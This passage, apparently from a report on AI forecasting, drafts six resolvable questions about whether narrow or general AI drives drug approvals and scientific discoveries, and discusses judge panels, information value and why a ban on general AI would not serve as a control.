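Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to have 45% of those sales in 2040, and the public expected 15%. The question captures a real disagreement, but mostly one about whether AI of any kind will matter. To count, a drug needs "significant use of AI techniques" and a discovery process that probably couldn't have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. A drug that depended on AlphaFold 3 could count, while one that depended on its 2020 predecessor might not, even though both systems are narrow. Some panellists asked whether old statistical methods such as random forests were AI.

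Sales are also a noisy measure. Several panellists pointed out that one blockbuster drug could account for most of the total. A useful drug for a rare disease would add little to it.

The Millennium question has better rules. If people solve a problem with AI's help, five mathematicians from the field vote on whether the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. But the question would resolve yes for either a specialised prover or a general language model. In 2025 many of the more optimistic panellists were thinking of Google DeepMind's work on Navier–Stokes, but the claim came from OpenAI's general model instead.

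A question's resolution rules can also matter more than the mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, because of Clay's two-year wait after publication, and 40% for 2030. OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, can't resolve the 2027 question as yes even if it is entirely correct.

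The popular Metaculus questions in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison include when a machine will pass a demanding Turing test, when machines will match human intelligence, and whether anyone will emulate a human brain. These questions help forecast when general AI will arrive, but someone could answer them all correctly without knowing whether cancer research needs it. Metaculus's AI Pathways milestones are about science, but they don't isolate the contribution of narrow systems.

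Forecasters on Good Judgment Open (2025), another public forecasting site, predicted how many drugs found with Insilico Medicine's AI platforms would have entered US-registered phase 3 trials by 30 September 2025. As a group, they gave zero a 95% probability, and the answer was zero. Because they were so confident, the answer could be expected to provide at most about 0.3 bits of information on any subject.

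Good Judgment Open (2026) asked how many of four AI drug companies, including Insilico and Isomorphic Labs, would announce a first regulatory filing for a new drug between February and May 2026. Early forecasts were 50% for one company and 35% for none, so this question was much more uncertain. But a filing is only a request to start human trials, and some filings would be unsurprising under all three views. Both questions name companies known for specialised systems, and neither has a rule for cases where a company used a general agent.

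The exception is *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass*, on Manifold. It specifies the kind of system and the evidence that counts: a paper, a statement from the developer or a patent that describes the system's role. However, the drug only had to pass phase 1, which is a low bar, so a better question can keep the other rules and set a higher one.

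### Three questions about drugs

The six draft questions below use the earlier working rule for what counts as "general". In all of them, teams may use any general model released before 1 January 2027, and a "new" general model is one released on or after that date. The questions are therefore about further development of general models, as are the arrival dates in the definition of delay.

Will the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a drug by 31 December 2033 that meets three conditions: a narrow AI system designed its molecule, no previously approved drug acts on its target, and no new general model chose the target or the molecule?

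The approval date comes from the FDA's list of new drugs, and the drug's development history from the company's papers and patents. A panel of five drug discovery specialists decides whether the narrow system was essential. The rule about new targets excludes zasocitinib, whose likely approval would provide little evidence. At the average pace BIO measured, a drug would have to enter phase 3 by about May 2029 to meet the deadline.

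As in the earlier example of an approved drug, a yes is most likely under narrow sufficiency and least likely under the other-limits view, and would not be very surprising under general necessity. The question could mislead if very few candidates reach phase 3. At BIO's rates, a drug that enters phase 3 has about a 52% chance of approval, so with a single candidate the answer would be close to a coin toss.

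**Draft 2.** By 31 December 2040, will the FDA approve a drug for which an agent built on a new general model chose both the target and the molecule?

The company would have to deposit the agent's logs with a neutral archive before phase 1, and a panel would open them after approval. The date is late because BIO puts the average time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. Success in phase 2, which could come by about 2036, would be a useful early sign.

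Approval is fairly likely under general necessity and unlikely under the other-limits view, at least by 2040. But it could easily happen under narrow sufficiency too, because companies will probably give agents this work even where older tools would have done it just as well. To help distinguish narrow sufficiency from general necessity, specialists with narrow tools could submit a sealed list of their 20 best targets for the same disease, and the drug wouldn't count if the agent's target was on the list.

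Will at least 26 of the 60 drugs on a public list, all aimed at new targets that narrow AI systems chose, advance from phase 2 to phase 3 by 31 December 2033?

The organisers would add each drug to the list before its phase 2 trial began, so companies couldn't nominate only drugs that had already succeeded. The list would close at the end of 2028. Trial registries and company announcements would supply the results. The chance that 26 or more of the listed drugs advance is about 1% if their true rate is no better than BIO's industry rate of 28.9%, and about 88% if it is 50%.

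A yes would be very surprising under the other-limits view, as would the 60 successes out of 100 imagined earlier. A yes is also somewhat less likely under general necessity than under narrow sufficiency, because Amodei expects the hard part of biology to need an AI that can do closer to all of a researcher's job.

But success rates differ between diseases, so a list full of easier ones would do well because of its mix of diseases. The panel should work out an expected rate for each disease and adjust the threshold to match. Companies can also push a weak drug into phase 3 because investors want good news. Filling the list may be difficult as well. According to the background notes that Murphy and colleagues gave to LEAP's panellists, 67 AI-discovered molecules were in trials at the end of 2023, across all phases and all kinds of target. Once there are enough targets chosen by new general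 models, a second list for them would make the question far more useful.

### Three questions about discoveries

Will agents built on new general models produce at least twice as many laboratory-confirmed results as human teams with the same specialised tools, budget and time, in the first such comparison to finish by 31 December 2029?

This comparison is the half of the two-by-two design in which everyone has the tools. The organisers would register the plan before the work began, with at least 100 problems drawn from three sciences. Independent laboratories would test the results without knowing where they came from. If the human teams solve 20 problems, the agents would need to solve 40, a gap that luck would rarely produce. A three-person panel would check that the comparison followed its plan. If nobody runs such a comparison, the question is void.

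As with the doubled yield in the earlier example, a yes has a probability of about one half under general necessity and is unlikely under the other two views.

This draft question could mislead in either direction. The organisers may choose easily checked problems, which suit agents, or hire human teams who care little about the outcome. A large lead on small problems might also not change when a cure arrives.

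When a panel of experts ranks 50 recent experimental findings in 2031 without knowing their origins, will the top five include one that a general AI agent chose to pursue?

Two independent laboratories must first have repeated the agent's finding. The agent must have picked both the question and the method, and the panel's secretary would check the logs to confirm this. An editor would rewrite all 50 findings in the same style so that the prose doesn't reveal which finding is the agent's.

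The organisers should enter only one agent-chosen finding among the 50. If agents' findings were no better than average, a single entry would have a 10% chance of reaching the top five, but with five entries the chance that at least one did would be 42%.

At the start of 2026, frontier agents scored below 20% on tasks that involve replicating whole papers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though newer models may already do better. A high ranking for an agent's finding is most likely if general AI is necessary, but it could also happen if narrow AI is sufficient, because an agent might find something important that people would have found a year later. Blinding the experts only works if companies hold back their announcements until the vote is over, because most biologists had heard of Anthropic's enzyme system within weeks.

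**Draft 6.** Will a panel credit new general models with at least a quarter of the discoveries that are made after 1 January 2027 and win a major science prize by 31 December 2040?

The organisers would fix the list of prizes in advance, for example the science Nobels, the Lasker Awards and the Breakthrough Prizes. For each winning discovery, the panel would estimate how much later it would have come without new general models, and how much later if narrow systems had also stopped improving. General AI would be credited if the first delay was longer than the threshold D, and narrow AI would be credited if narrow progress alone saved more than D. A discovery could count for both or neither, and the organisers would publish the share of discoveries in each category.

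Of the six draft questions, this one comes closest to what people are arguing about. General models' share of the credits should reach a quarter fairly often if the general necessity view is right, but only rarely under the other two views. Many prize committees wait decades to recognise a discovery, and AlphaFold's Nobel came unusually quickly, so the early winners will be unrepresentative. Committees may also favour a famous AI system, or avoid one because they want to honour people. The question should be void if there are fewer than 20 eligible discoveries, because the share would then be too unstable to use.

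### How the six compare

The next table gives illustrative probabilities of a yes to each question under each view. It also shows how much each answer would be expected to reduce uncertainty about which view is right, first for someone who considers all three views equally likely, and then for someone who has ruled out the other-limits view and considers the other two equally likely.

| Draft | Narrow sufficiency | General necessity | Other limits | Removed, all three views | Removed, narrow against general |
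|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow-designed drug | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| 2. Agent-chosen drug | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| 3. Phase 2 list | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 4. Teams against agents | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| 5. Blinded ranking | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| 6. Prizes | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7.5% | 10.5% |

Percentages this small can still be good scores. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, the best question removed only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and the best of the popular platform questions removed 0.3%. That study covered a different subject, so its figures are only a rough guide to what counts as a good score here.

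Draft 4 separates the answers best and also resolves first. Draft 1 would get the most newspaper coverage but separates them worst, mainly because a yes is quite likely whether science needs narrow or general AI. This ranking depends on the guessed probabilities. If the probability of a doubling when general AI is needed is 0.3 instead of 0.5, draft 4 removes about 5% of the uncertainty between narrow and general instead of 15%. Readers who disagree with the guesses can substitute their own, and interviews would be a good way to collect other estimates.

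The scores can't simply be added, because the answers will be related. For instance, a faster FDA would make a yes more likely for both draft questions about approvals. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking their forecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. Six questions have 64 combinations, probably more than anyone would fill in carefully, so starting with three or four would be sensible.

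### Who should judge

Nearly all of these draft questions need a panel to judge the outcome, and a careless panel could ruin a good question. LEAP's rules are a reasonable model. If the public record doesn't settle whether AI discovered a drug, at least five specialists decide by majority vote. None of them can be a member of the forecasting panel, because they would then be judging their own predictions.

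For this dispute, the judges should also not work for or own shares in an AI company, and should have no public position on whether anyone should build general AI. Five such people would be hard to find in some fields. Alternatively, each of the three camps could nominate one judge, and those three could choose the rest.

Before discussing the case, each judge should privately estimate how many years later the discovery would have come without new general models. If the judges were asked "Was general AI important?" instead, each might use a different standard. Suppose five judges answer 1 year, 2 years, 4 years, 9 years and "never". The median is 4 years, so with a D of 5 years the discovery earns no credit for general AI. An average would be useless here because "never" is an infinite delay.

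Mistakes by the panel make a question less informative. If a result has a probability of 0.5 under general necessity and 0.1 under narrow sufficiency, the likelihood ratio is 5. If the panel reports the wrong answer 20% of the time, the probabilities of a reported yes become 0.5 and 0.26, and the ratio drops to 1.9.

The organisers could estimate the error rate beforehand by giving two separate panels the same 30 past discoveries, some made with AI and some without, and counting how often the panels disagree. Frequent disagreement would show that the question wasn't ready, though agreement wouldn't prove that both panels were right.

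### Why a ban on general AI would not be a control

A ban on general AI in one country would be a poor test of what narrow systems can do alone. Suppose one country bans new general models in 2027 and the rest of the world doesn't. Its patients would still receive drugs that foreign companies had found with general AI, and its scientists would still read foreign papers. If cancer deaths fell equally fast there and elsewhere, that could mean general AI wasn't needed for the decline, or that the country had imported all the benefits.

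A worldwide ban would stop those imports, but it would also remove the comparison, because we would see something like TN, the arrival date with narrow progress only, and would have to guess TG. Investors might also respond to the ban by moving their money into specialised models, which would make narrow AI look better than it would have without the ban, or by leaving AI altogether, which would make it look worse.

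Conditional forecasts have a similar problem. A forecaster might expect slow medical progress if governments ban general AI, because the most likely reason for a ban is a disaster that would also disrupt laboratories. That forecast could be accurate without showing how the ban itself affected progress.

Some partial substitutes remain:

- **Delayed access.** A funder could give half of its laboratories each new general model at once and the other half the same model two years later. That measures the effect of a two-year lag on ordinary research. It can't measure the effect of ten years without new models, and the late group would still learn from everyone else's results.
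- **Removal from a working system.** Engineers could replace the general model in an automated laboratory with an older one or a specialised program, and run the same project again. This is cheap, but people might have designed a quite different system if they had never had the general model.
- **Forecasts of other forecasts.** LEAP is considering methods that reward people for how their answers compare with other people's when no true answer is available. One is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict the median of another careful group. It would allow a contest about TN itself, though everyone could agree and be wrong.

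The time between a discovery and the next independent one may be the best of these substitutes. Laboratories could deposit dated, encrypted summaries of unpublished findings with a neutral archive. When a company announced a discovery by a general model, the archive would check whether anyone else had already deposited it, and would keep checking in later years. If a group without new general models deposited the same finding eight months later, the delay without those models would have been at most eight months. If nobody had done so after ten years, that would be some evidence of a long delay, although people might also have stopped looking once the answer was public. Such an archive could have quickly settled much of Mestre's dispute with Anthropic.
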